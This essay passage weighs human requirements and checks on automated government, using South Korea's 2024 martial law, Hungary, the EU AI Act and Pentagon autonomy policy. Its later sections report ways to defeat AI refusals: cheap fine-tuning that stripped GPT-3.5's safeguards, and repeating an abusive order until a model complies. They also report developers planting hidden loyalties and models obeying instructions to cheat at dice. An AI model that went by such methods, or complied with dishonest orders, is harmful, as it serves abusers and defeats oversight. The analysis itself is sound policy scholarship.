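South Korea's constitution has a rule of this kind, which requires the armed forces to stay politically neutral. The judges who tried the commanders relied on it. It is harder to say whether the rule influenced anyone that night, but soldiers who have learned that they must stay out of politics have a reason to hesitate when they are sent into a parliament.

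An obvious weakness of the study is that strong constraints may partly be a result of secure democracy, since politicians who already accept that they may lose the next election have less reason to resist independent courts. Graham, Miller and Strøm account for several differences between countries, but they could not assign constitutions at random. Democracies also collapse fairly rarely, so there are a limited number of failures to study. Even so, the three kinds of rule had different effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all friction protects liberty, or that none does.

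### Is the fear of dictators useful?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such precautions deserve much credit. Their paper "Tyrannophobia" (2009) is named for an excessive fear of dictatorship. Americans have suspected one President after another of wanting to be a dictator, including Andrew Jackson, Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and the country has never had one. Believers in checks will credit the suspicion, but Posner and Vermeule reply that there would also have been no dictators if the danger had never been serious.

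The best predictor of a democracy's survival seems to be wealth. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that no democracy between 1950 and 1990 collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, when its income was about $6,000 a head in 1985 prices. Many of the survivors had parliamentary governments with few formal checks on the majority. If wealth is what protects democracies, a rich country doesn't need to protect itself by denying its executive useful powers. Denying them could even help someone seize power, if a government too weak to handle a crisis drives the public towards somebody who promises to handle it alone.

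The finding about wealth is strong, but it doesn't explain how wealth protects democracy. Rich countries tend to have educated officials, independent newspapers and people who can afford to spend a night outside parliament. South Korea was far richer in 2024 than Argentina had been in 1975, and its democracy survived, as Posner and Vermeule would predict. It survived because particular people delayed helicopters and climbed walls, and because those who got inside parliament had a rule to follow. Wealth and checks may need each other to protect democracy.

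Hungary is evidence against relying on wealth alone to protect democracy. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and just over two thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, enough to write a new constitution without anyone else's agreement. They also forced hundreds of judges into early retirement. By the end of the decade V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that rates political systems, no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although its income per person was far above Przeworski's threshold. Hungary still held elections, and there had been no military coup. Wealth may protect a country much better against a coup than against a slow takeover by people who keep winning elections.

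### When deadlock gives someone an excuse

Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who had studied how democracies collapsed, thought that one common check, electing the president and the legislature separately, was itself dangerous. In "The Perils of Presidentialism" (1990), he argued that when the two disagree, both can claim to speak for the people, and there is no democratic principle for deciding between them. Fixed terms make the dispute hard to end. A prime minister who loses parliament's support can resign or call an election, but a president and a hostile legislature may be stuck with each other for years. Linz warned that the army might be tempted to settle the dispute.

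Yoon's government fits this description well. He won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and his opponents won the Assembly by a wide margin in April 2024. He could not dissolve the Assembly, and his term ran until 2027. The opposition brought 22 impeachment motions against officials, and he vetoed its bills. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the Constitutional Court blamed both Yoon and the opposition for failing to compromise.

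The courts nevertheless rejected deadlock as a justification. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that the trial court said one cannot steal a candle just because one wants to read the Bible. The Constitutional Court had also found that the government was less paralysed than Yoon claimed. Only two of the impeachment trials were still going on, the laws he disliked had not taken effect because he had used his veto to block them, and the Assembly had not yet voted on the next year's budget.

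Evidence also suggests that Yoon had wanted an emergency for some time. Courts have convicted him over drones that flew to Pyongyang in October 2024, which prosecutors say he sent to provoke North Korea and so create grounds for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to balloons full of rubbish that the North had sent south. Shin and Lee report in *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot* that an appeal court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 in December 2026. If the prosecutors are right, the legal requirement of an emergency nearly led to one, because it gave him a reason to provoke North Korea.

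Between 1946 and 2002, a little over 4 per cent of presidential democracies collapsed in an average year, compared with less than 2 per cent of parliamentary ones. The gap is consistent with Linz's argument, but José Antonio Cheibub, in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), attributes it to earlier military rule. Presidential democracies, especially in Latin America, have more often followed military dictatorships, and democracies with that history tend to be fragile under either system because their armies are used to intervening. Once Cheibub accounts for this history, the choice of system makes no clear difference. He also found that presidents without a majority often form coalitions, and that democracies were not more likely to fall when president and legislature were at odds.

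Cheibub's reply weakens the claim that deadlock commonly destroys democracies. Deadlock may still do so occasionally, and some armies may have first got into the habit of intervening because politicians were deadlocked. South Korea doesn't help decide between deadlock and military habit as explanations, because it has a president and also spent decades under governments run by generals.

In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who lacked a majority in Congress, closed it with the army's support and took control of the courts. Polls suggested that about four in five Peruvians approved. Prices had been rising by thousands of per cent a year when he took office, and a guerrilla war was killing thousands of people. Yoon had a similar complaint about his legislature but no comparable crisis or public support. Obstruction gave both men a reason to act, but it probably helped only Fujimori,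 because many Peruvians already thought their institutions had failed them.

### The cost of building things

Voters may tolerate a strongman because ordinary government no longer delivers anything. For modern democracies, this is more worrying than the possibility that voters will drop checks because they fear bribed politicians. Francis Fukuyama popularised the word "vetocracy" for a system in which too many people can stop the government from acting. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that American institutions always gave people many ways to block action, but became much harder to operate once the parties moved apart and organised interests learned to use these vetoes. Courts and Congress took over decisions that officials would make in other rich countries. The results were slow and poor, so the public trusted government less and gave it less money and freedom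 to do its job, which made the results worse.

Several books published in 2025 apply this to construction. *Abundance*, by Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, uses California's high-speed railway as an example. In 2008 voters approved nearly $10 billion in bonds for a line between Los Angeles and San Francisco that was supposed to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. The estimate has since passed $100 billion, and no passenger has travelled on the line. Lawsuits, land negotiations and years of environmental review all contributed to the delays and higher costs, although the state also began without enough money to finish.

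Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* explains how well-meaning people created these obstacles. Early progressives wanted to give capable officials more power. One result was Robert Moses, who drove highways through New York neighbourhoods for decades and was almost impossible to stop. A later generation reacted by giving residents and campaigners ways to challenge such officials in court. Each new right made sense, but together they left nobody able to make a final decision. Dunkelman thinks this failure has helped populists who say that government doesn't work.

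Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow provide the best measurements in "Infrastructure Costs" (2023). They found that the United States spent more than three times as much, after inflation, to build a mile of interstate highway in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Harder terrain does not explain the increase, and labour and material prices explain little of it. Rising incomes and house prices statistically account for about half. They also find signs that "citizen voice" mattered, meaning residents' growing ability to influence projects through new laws, courts and organised campaigns. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

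Some of the extra money paid for better treatment of residents. The cheap highways of the 1960s imposed large external costs, in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, on people whose homes lay in the way and on those left beside the traffic. A noise barrier or a detour around a neighbourhood moves some of that cost from the residents to the public budget. Brooks and Liscow's figures can't separate this spending from the cost of delay and waste.

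### A railway and an arrest

Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025) describes China as an engineering state and America as a society of lawyers. China began building a high-speed line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2008, the year of California's vote, and opened it in 2011. But Wang also recounts how the same government enforced its one-child policy with forced abortions and sterilisations, and locked 25 million people in their homes in Shanghai in 2022. Officials who could clear a railway route in months could also treat people as an engineering problem. Wang would like each country to become a little more like the other.

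A state can make railways easier to build without making arrests easier only if different rules restrain the two, and in some ways they clearly do. A judge reviewing an arrest decides one fairly narrow question, whether police had grounds for it. In the United States, the judge generally has to decide within 48 hours if police had no warrant, and police who can't justify the arrest must let the person go. The delay is short and protects the person the state wants to lock up. A railway may need permission from dozens of agencies and landowners over many years. Some of them are protecting a home or a river, while others want to be paid for their consent. Removing half of those permissions would not make it easier to jail a journalist.

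American history supports this. The separation of powers and the constitutional rules on arrests already existed in the 1960s, when highways were cheap, so they cannot have caused the later increase by themselves. Other democracies are better evidence. The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, estimated in 2023 that New York's Second Avenue Subway cost at least eight times as much as it would have under the practices of cheaper countries, such as Italy and Sweden. Italy has many veto players, with two equally powerful chambers and frequent coalition governments. Much of the difference came from oversized stations, too many workers and poor management of consultants, which have little to do with liberty.

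But the two kinds of friction sometimes depend on the same institutions. A court that can halt a highway because officials ignored the law can also halt a deportation for the same reason, and a government that resents the first ruling may try to weaken the court. Officials also abused their power in the 1960s, when few people could challenge them. The FBI secretly harassed civil rights leaders while planners demolished Black neighbourhoods for highways, and much of the later distrust came from discovering what officials had done. I think the evidence is consistent with a state making building easier while keeping its protections against arrest, but no study has followed countries that tried this and measured whether their governments later abused power more often.

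The danger of letting projects skip the rules depends largely on who chooses the projects. In 2020 Orbán's government issued a decree creating a special economic zone around a Samsung battery factory in Göd, a town near Budapest that the opposition had recently won. The government said the zone would protect jobs and investment during the pandemic. The decree gave control of the area and its business taxes to the county council, which Orbán's party ran, and the town lost a large part of its income. A law that shortens reviews for every factory gives a minister much less opportunity to target an opposition town than one that lets him choose the factory.

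## Does the argument carry over from separate branches to human requirements?

South Korea's National Assembly had constitutional power to end Yoon's martial law, but the officers and soldiers whose slowness gave it time to vote had no such power. Brandeis was defending bodies like the Assembly when he praised friction. Anyone who uses his argument to justify human requirements needs it to apply to the officers and soldiers too.

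### Officials who argue back

The American law professor Michael Livermore makes the strongest case that the argument carries over, in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, December 2025). He thinks that in a liberal democracy even an elected government should meet some resistance from its own staff. Officials provide this resistance when they argue with one another, object to what their superiors want and delay decisions they oppose. The usual theory of organisations treats an official as an agent who should faithfully carry out his principal's wishes, which Livermore considers the wrong ideal for a liberal democracy.

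Livermore distinguishes an "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, from an "algoarchy", in which those people are gone. In an algoarchy, orders from the top reach citizens without argument or delay, and the state becomes more powerful while fewer people control it. He doesn't think a human in the loop is enough to prevent this, because workers who sit alone in cubicles and click "approve" have only formal control. He wants institutions in which people can contest a decision and often do.

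An episode from Germany supports him. On 13 March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Most senior civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and officials at the central bank would not release money to him without a valid signature. He gave up after four days. The strike probably did more to defeat him than the civil servants did, but a payment system that executed orders from whoever controlled the chancellery might have paid him.

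Livermore's own examples are less dramatic. Albania has announced that an AI avatar will choose the suppliers for public contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year, in the hope of ending corruption. He thinks this may be defensible, but adds that officials also use contracts to bring newer communities into politics, and that those communities may later challenge the governing coalition. It is hard to see how a rule could protect that use of contracts and still stop officials from awarding them to relatives. Livermore also worries about losing caseworkers who respond to a disabled person's circumstances and prosecutors who respond to demands for leniency.

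Most of these people use discretion to fit a general rule to a particular case. That can be humane, but a caseworker who bends a rule for one claimant does not make a coup harder. The argument from friction depends on officials who can say no to the government, as the central bankers did.

### Inefficiency on purpose

Legal scholars had already proposed keeping some inefficiency when automating law enforcement. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. With traffic cameras, a computer can already do all three by photographing the car, deciding that its owner broke the law and posting the fine.

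An earlier experiment showed that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets in an hour's commute. On the same route there were at most two police cars on any day, and often none. Legislators probably set speed limits on the assumption that the police would miss most offences and forgive some of the rest. Perfect enforcement therefore makes the law much harsher, although nobody has voted to change it.

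Hartzog and his co-authors propose that a state which automates one stage should deliberately keep people and delay at another, usually a later one. For example, a person should review the offences that cameras find, or hear the appeals when a program decides who is guilty. Their best support from existing law is the rule that police need authorisation before they tap a phone or attach a GPS tracker to a car, even though the equipment could follow far more people than judges will approve.

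Hartzog and colleagues admit that the proposal has drawbacks. Preserving police discretion also lets officers keep abusing it, such as by stopping drivers because of their race. A camera that tickets everyone who speeds doesn't have that fault. They also say the inefficiency should be proportional to the automation, but don't provide a way to measure either.

*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes delays that engineers have built into computer systems. One stock exchange, IEX, sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, which takes 350 millionths of a second. The delay stops very fast traders from exploiting their speed, and ordinary investors don't notice it. The iPhone the paper describes allowed four wrong passcodes without a penalty, then imposed a wait of one minute after the fifth, five after the sixth, fifteen after the seventh and eighth, and an hour after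 the ninth. An owner who mistypes twice doesn't have to wait, but the delays add up to 96 minutes for a thief who makes nine wrong guesses.

These delays avoid a problem with Brandeis's friction, which slows honest government along with abuse. The iPhone's designers could make the delays fall mainly on thieves because thieves guess more often than owners do. Some abuses of state power also involve more actions than ordinary government work does. For example, a rule could let the police search a few names in a database immediately but impose longer waits as the number grows. That would hardly affect a murder investigation, but it would obstruct an attempt to identify everyone at a demonstration.

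But both the cable and the phone work without a person to say no. Ohm and Frankle therefore support deliberate friction much more than they support human requirements. They also warn that people will look for ways round any delay, and they like the cable partly because an inspector can see it. A minister can get round a human requirement by leaving the person in place and giving him four seconds for each decision.

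### Who can punish a refusal?

Unlike a senator, who has legal powers of his own and a personal motive to defend them, a clerk who refuses an order usually has neither. His superior can discipline him or give the work to someone else, and refusing gains him only a clear conscience.

People in other posts are better protected, as these American examples show.

| Who refuses | Who can punish the refusal | What the refusal stops |
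|---|---|---|
| A chamber of Congress | Voters, at the next election | The bill |
| A juror in a criminal trial | Nobody, for an honest vote | A conviction, at least until a retrial |
| A federal judge asked for a search warrant | Congress, by impeachment | The search, unless an exception applies or another judge agrees |
| A civil servant with job protection | A superior who can show a proper reason | Little, if a colleague will do the work |
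| An employee without job protection | A superior, at once | Little, if a colleague will do the work |

Jurors did not always have this protection. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of holding an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up overnight without food, and when they still would not convict, it fined them. One juror, Edward Bushell, refused to pay and went to prison. Chief Justice John Vaughan released him and ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. Trials already had juries before this ruling, but ordinary jurors could now refuse to convict without expecting to go to jail.

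Brandeis's argument therefore carries over quite well to jurors and judges, but badly to a clerk whose employer can replace him. A state could give other people some of a juror's protection by choosing them by lot for a short term, banning any penalty for refusing, and making the decision lapse when they refuse instead of passing it to a more willing colleague. The last probably matters most, because otherwise a refusal only changes who does the work.

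Professional loyalty can partly replace the ambition that Madison counted on. A doctor or lawyer who does something disgraceful for the government may lose the respect of colleagues outside it, or even the licence to practise. In South Korea, military lawyers objected to the plan to take the Election Commission's servers. But professional loyalty is a weaker motive than a senator's ambition, and a government can avoid it by hiring people who don't belong to a profession.

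### Inside a single branch

Even if officials had more protection, the reasons for having separate branches might not apply to them. Herz and Stack argue in *The False Allure of the Anti-Accumulation Principle* (2022) that the Constitution does not forbid one agency to make rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them, as some judges and scholars think it does. They point out that Madison's warning in Federalist 47 was part of his defence of a Constitution that mixes powers, and that he objected only to one branch holding the whole power of another. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) a unanimous Supreme Court said that the separation of powers does not determine how authority is divided within a branch.

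Herz and Stack test the idea by imagining an environmental agency split into three, with one part writing rules, another enforcing them and another judging cases. An industry that had captured the old agency would have just as much influence over the new ones, because the President would appoint all three heads and could dismiss any who displeased him. They also imagine giving every agency two heads who, like the House and the Senate, must both agree to a regulation. The President could dismiss one at will and the other only for cause. They think this would do little except make regulations harder to produce. After *Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss both heads at will anyway.

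This weakens the claim that the American Constitution already requires people to do the executive's work, but does less damage to the claim that a legislature would be wise to require it. Herz and Stack accept that checks inside the government are necessary to prevent abuse, but say a state can have them without separating functions. They think many of the real worries about agencies concern fair treatment, such as a prosecutor who also acts as judge, and they would deal with those under the constitutional guarantee of due process. On that ground, a person who faces deportation might have a strong claim to a human judge, but a taxpayer whose return needs a routine sum would not.

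### When the official is the problem

Officials can also obstruct a lawful government or deny people their rights. Before 1965, the county clerks who registered voters in Mississippi could ask an applicant to interpret a section of the state constitution and then decide whether the answer was good enough. They used this power to reject Black citizens, even though the national Constitution had guaranteed their right to vote since 1870. Only about 7 per cent of the state's Black adults were registered. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended such tests and let the federal government send its own examiners, and within about two years close to 60 per cent were registered.

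The clerks were the worst kind of human requirement, because each could refuse an applicant, who had little hope of getting the refusal overturned. Automation can remove that kind of veto. In 2016 Oregon began automatically registering eligible citizens to vote when they dealt with the state's motor vehicle agency, unless they opted out, so no clerk has to approve of them first.

Livermore defends officials who "slow walk decisions they oppose". That phrase covers a colonel who stalls an illegal attack on parliament, but also a tax inspector who overrules the voters by stalling a tax cut because he voted for the other party. If delay by officials protects liberty only when they happen to have good politics, it is a weak safeguard, and a government that expects sabotage will have a respectable reason to replace those officials with machines.

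A narrower rule would protect officials who refuse orders they reasonably believe to be unlawful, require them to object openly, and send the dispute to a judge within hours. The judge would quickly rule against the inspector. But the rule would not have covered the stalling that helped in Seoul. Many people will stall when they are too frightened to refuse outright. A state that protects only open refusal loses that help but gets officials it can rely on in ordinary times.

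### The price rises as machines improve

The Senate costs about the same to run whether the government makes a thousand decisions a year or a billion. A rule that a person must make each decision costs more with every one, and the gap between the person and the machine can widen. The cost has two parts, the extra pay and the difference in mistakes:

extra cost per decision = (person's cost − machine's cost) + (person's error rate − machine's error rate) × harm per error

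Suppose a state must decide disability benefit claims and each serious mistake does $1,000 of harm. All figures in this table are invented.

| | Person | Early machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the decision | $40 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Chance of a serious mistake | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Expected harm from mistakes | $50 | $80 | $20 |
| Total | $90 | $81 | $20.10 |

At first, the requirement costs $9 a claim, because the person's better judgement nearly offsets her wages. Once the machine improves, the requirement costs almost $70 a claim, although she does her job as well as before. Most of the increase is the cost of the mistakes, which disabled people bear rather than the treasury. Livermore likewise writes that the pressure to use algorithms will become harder to resist as they improve.

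The protection may also become more valuable as machines improve, because a much better machine might replace a whole ministry, while an early one that still needs people to run it can't. But voters see the cost every year and would see the benefit only if someone tried to seize power. One compromise is to let the machine decide and have a person approve the result, but that would recreate Livermore's cubicles.

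### Two people and a face

The European Union's AI Act includes a human requirement of this type for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

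Suppose a football club uses such a system to find banned fans, and it wrongly picks out 100 people in a season. If a steward catches 90 per cent of the false matches, ten innocent people get into trouble. A second steward who is equally careful and makes up her own mind reduces that to one. If she usually agrees with her colleague, the number stays close to ten, which is why the word "separately" in the law matters.

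A recital to the act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, makes the requirement easier to meet. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The same employer can therefore dismiss both. They also only have to confirm who somebody is, so two honest verifiers could correctly identify a journalist for a government that was hunting for her.

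The rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where requiring two verifiers is disproportionate under EU or national law. So the football club must always use two people, but the police, who can lock someone up, may be exempt. This is nearly the reverse of what Brandeis's argument supports, because the exception covers the parts of the state that use force.

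The EU relies on a different check when police use live facial recognition in public places. The act generally requires them to get permission from a judge or an independent authority first, although in an emergency they may start without it and must apply within 24 hours. A judge can ask why the police want to find someone, and the police can't dismiss her. One judge is probably better than two verifiers at preventing tyranny, although the verifiers are better at catching a bad photograph.

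Nobody yet knows how the two-person rule will work. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the start date for this group of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the act containing Article 14.

### Do the people in the loop do anything?

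In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a government can comply by adding a person at the end of the process. Others require more, such as Washington State's rule that a person must meaningfully review important decisions based on facial recognition.

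The 41 documents show what governments require of people, and Green used other researchers' experiments to judge whether people can meet those requirements. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests they can't do so reliably. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when they suspect it is faulty, and when they overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases. He thinks these policies can leave the public worse off, because they make a bad algorithm look safe and let its makers blame a junior employee when it goes wrong.

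Newer tests mostly support his view. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a human reviewer who improves decisions today could make them worse in a few years as the AI improves.

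In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer seems to need a reason to object as well as the ability to spot a problem.

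These experiments measure whether people notice mistakes, but the argument from friction depends on whether they would refuse an order they knew to be wrong. A bored reviewer who approves a thousand bad loan decisions might still refuse to approve the arrest of the opposition. No experiment can safely test that. The soldiers in Seoul could see that they were outside their own parliament, but the evidence shows that a reviewer who sees one small case at a time may never realise what she is taking part in.

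Green would therefore move the human decision to an earlier stage. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the explanation and a democratic process had approved it. This puts the friction at a stage where a refusal can stop the whole system, but it gives no protection if someone misuses the system after approval.

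### Machines that refuse

If people are needed mainly because they can refuse, a state could instead use machines that refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose such machines in "Law-Following AI" (2025). They fear "AI henchmen" that would do whatever their user wanted regardless of the law, so they want developers to design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. They think a state should be especially strict about the agents it uses for government work. They also argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights.

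AI agents that refuse illegal orders would preserve refusal at very low cost, since an AI tax inspector that won't open an illegal investigation costs no more than one that will. They would also answer the complaint about officials who obstruct elected governments, because they would carry out any lawful tax cut. But they would also carry out lawful steps towards tyranny. Orbán changed Hungary largely through valid laws, and an agent that checked each of them might have found nothing to refuse. When the law is unclear, somebody has to decide how the agents should interpret it, and a president would want his own lawyers to do so.

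In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic goes further and asks the model to refuse to be one of the "many hands" in any illegitimate seizure of power, even one that Anthropic itself orders. Legitimacy is a broader test than legality because it also covers whether power was won fairly and remains accountable, so it could catch some steps that a purely legal test would miss. The drawback is that a private company decides, through how it trains the model, when a state's own software should disobey the government.

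Claude is also supposed to refuse differently from the people in Seoul. Under Anthropic's constitution, it should object openly or decline, without deceiving its users or secretly doing a worse job. For now, it should also basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. These limits make sense because an AI that secretly sabotaged its instructions would be dangerous if its judgement were wrong. But they also prevent Claude from stalling in secret, as people in Seoul did when they loitered at a rest stop on the way to the Election Commission, or from phoning a newspaper. A plotter would get an open refusal and could try another system.

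Someone giving a model an abusive order could also keep repeating it. If the model refuses 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. A general who kept repeating such an order to a colonel would probably be arrested before the hundredth attempt. Using fifty copies of the same model would add little protection, because they tend to refuse or comply together.

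Experiments suggest that people are still more willing than AI models to refuse some dishonest requests. In "Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour" (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues instructed human helpers and several AI models to misreport dice rolls for money. The models were much more likely than the people to obey when told to cheat as much as possible. Explicitly forbidding cheating worked best at stopping the models, but a corrupt official would be unlikely to do that. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and the stakes were small, so newer systems may refuse more often, particularly when the wrong is obvious.

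Training can also remove a refusal. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety" (2023) that they got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model, by training it further on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Developers have since added defences, but a government that possesses a model and can retrain it doesn't have to go through the developer. It can sometimes make the change in an afternoon, without the weeks of delay and press attention involved in dismissing fifty officials.

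A refusing machine thus makes the protection depend on the developer, who decides what the model refuses, whether customers may change those refusals, and who can inspect the model. The developer could also build in a hidden loyalty to itself. Some of these powers could go to other institutions. Ohm and Frankle imagine a regulator keeping the stock exchange's cable in a room the regulator controls, so that the exchange couldn't quietly bypass the cable. A legislature or court could similarly hold and test an approved copy of the state's AI model, and no one could change the version in use without its agreement. The machine's refusal would then have some of the independent backing that a clerk's refusal usually lacks.

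### Machines that watch

Legislatures and courts could also use AI to supervise the executive. Forethought recommends giving several independent bodies access to advanced AI, partly so that the executive isn't the only one with it. This avoids many of the difficulties of relying on employees, because the people who check the government still have their own legal powers and rival interests.

A program could make supervision much more thorough. Suppose a ministry makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 20 of them are abusive. An inspector who reads a random 1 per cent has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the abuses. If she reads 10 per cent, the chance is about 88 per cent. A program could read all 10,000 and pass her the few hundred most suspicious. She would still decide what to do about them, but she would depend on the program not to miss the abuses.

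The legislature would also depend on whoever supplies the program. If the same company supplies both the ministry and the inspector, one hidden fault or loyalty could affect both, and the company could weaken supervision by withdrawing its best model. Buying from different developers would reduce this danger, as long as their models don't all make the same mistakes. For inspection to work, the ministry would have to hand over complete records, which an executive with something to hide will resist.

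Finding an abuse is useful only if someone can stop it, however good the program is. In Seoul, delay gave the Assembly time to meet, but a machine that carries out an order in seconds leaves no such time. A court that discovers the abuse afterwards must rely on others to enforce its ruling. In the United States, the Marshals Service usually does this, and it belongs to the Department of Justice, which is part of the executive branch the court may be trying to restrain.

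## How much should a state pay for human requirements when its rivals automate?

A government that keeps people in its army, police and ministries has to pay them and wait for them to do the work. If a rival state gives the same work to machines, the delay may be a bigger disadvantage than the expense. Writers who worry about AI and tyranny disagree about how much delay a free country can tolerate.

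*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of the argument from friction. Forethought worries most about the powers that only governments have: war, intelligence, surveillance and punishing crime. But it prefers safeguards that barely reduce what the state can do or how quickly it adopts AI, and it does not propose keeping soldiers and officials in their jobs. A footnote gives the reason: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition."

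For example, Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise some uses, and building weapons that will not work in certain places. It also wants the government to record everything it does with AI. Limiting each commander's force or keeping a record for auditors takes almost no time during an operation, so these measures could leave a state at little disadvantage against its rivals. Forethought does not say how much lost speed would be too much, which is the hard part of the question.

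In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) wants to automate the state and strengthen its checks at the same time. He thinks a country that only regulates AI and slows it down will lose to China, while one that automates its army and executive without new checks may never be free again. He would give legislatures and courts their own AI, under human control, so they can keep up with an automated executive.

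The weakness of this plan is that a ministry can buy software this year, but a legislature may need several years to set up an inspectorate that can follow what the software does. A law could close the gap by forbidding an agency to automate a function until its inspectors have working access to the records. That would delay some automation, so Fisher's approach has a drawback too.

Another objection is that people who fear concentrated power tend to forget what happens when nobody has enough of it. A world of rival factions may be unable to agree on anything in time, including how to control AI. A government also needs state capacity, meaning the ability to tax, enforce laws, build and fight, to restrain a powerful company. Poland–Lithuania shows that the danger is real, but not every human requirement adds to it. A state can require a person to approve an arrest and still tax and build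 as effectively as before.

Livermore, by contrast, thinks a liberal government should keep meeting resistance from its own officials even when machines could do their work better. He and Forethought agree about what the state would lose by replacing those officials, but Forethought hopes that records, limits and law-abiding software can make up for most of the loss. No state has automated enough of its government to show who is right.

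### When seconds matter

Waiting is most dangerous in combat. A missile flying low over the sea at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, and a ship may not detect it until it is 30 kilometres away. If a sailor then takes ten seconds to approve defensive fire, a third of the warning time is gone. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

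Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, concluded in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021) that countries were spending too little on military AI for their competition to count as an arms race. But he thought competition could still speed up war until people lost control of it, and that the fear of falling behind could lead armies to skimp on testing.

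The Pentagon now plans for that pressure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine says the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. The doctrine therefore treats full autonomy as a possible future need, and the article gives no evidence that a rival has already forced the military to adopt it.

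American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Scharre's group drafted Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force, but leaves open what is appropriate. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

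The directive is also the Pentagon's own policy rather than a law, so the department can change it or, as Forethought points out, withdraw it at any time. NDTV reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The directive may help prevent accidents, but it is a poor safeguard against an executive that wants to abuse its weapons, because the executive can rewrite it.

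### The white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human approval is least reliable where people most want it. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. When they see one, they have to guess from its movements and timing whether it is dangerous. Santoro says a model can use those clues too if they are regular enough to guide a soldier. When the situation is so new that the model fails, he argues, a frightened person with seconds to decide will probably not do better.

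He thinks the important choice is how to balance missed threats against false alarms, and that people should make it before the fighting starts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 white vans pass a checkpoint and ten carry explosives. On a sensitive setting, the detection system catches nine of the ten but also flags 2 per cent of the innocent vans, or about 20. On a cautious setting, it catches seven and flags only about five innocent vans. The cautious setting misses two more bombs but spares about 15 innocent vans. Unlike a soldier at the checkpoint, a government can debate that trade-off in advance.

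Santoro would still have people watching during the battle, but they would look for signs that the whole system was failing instead of checking each target. An accident in the Iraq War supports his view. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had misclassified the plane as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

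Santoro's argument is convincing about mistakes, and it fits Green's finding that people are bad at catching a computer's errors. But an order to fire on protesters is deliberate, so calibration would not fix it. His approach would also leave the decisive judgement to the few officials and engineers who choose the settings, so an official among them who wanted to misuse the system would need fewer people to cooperate.

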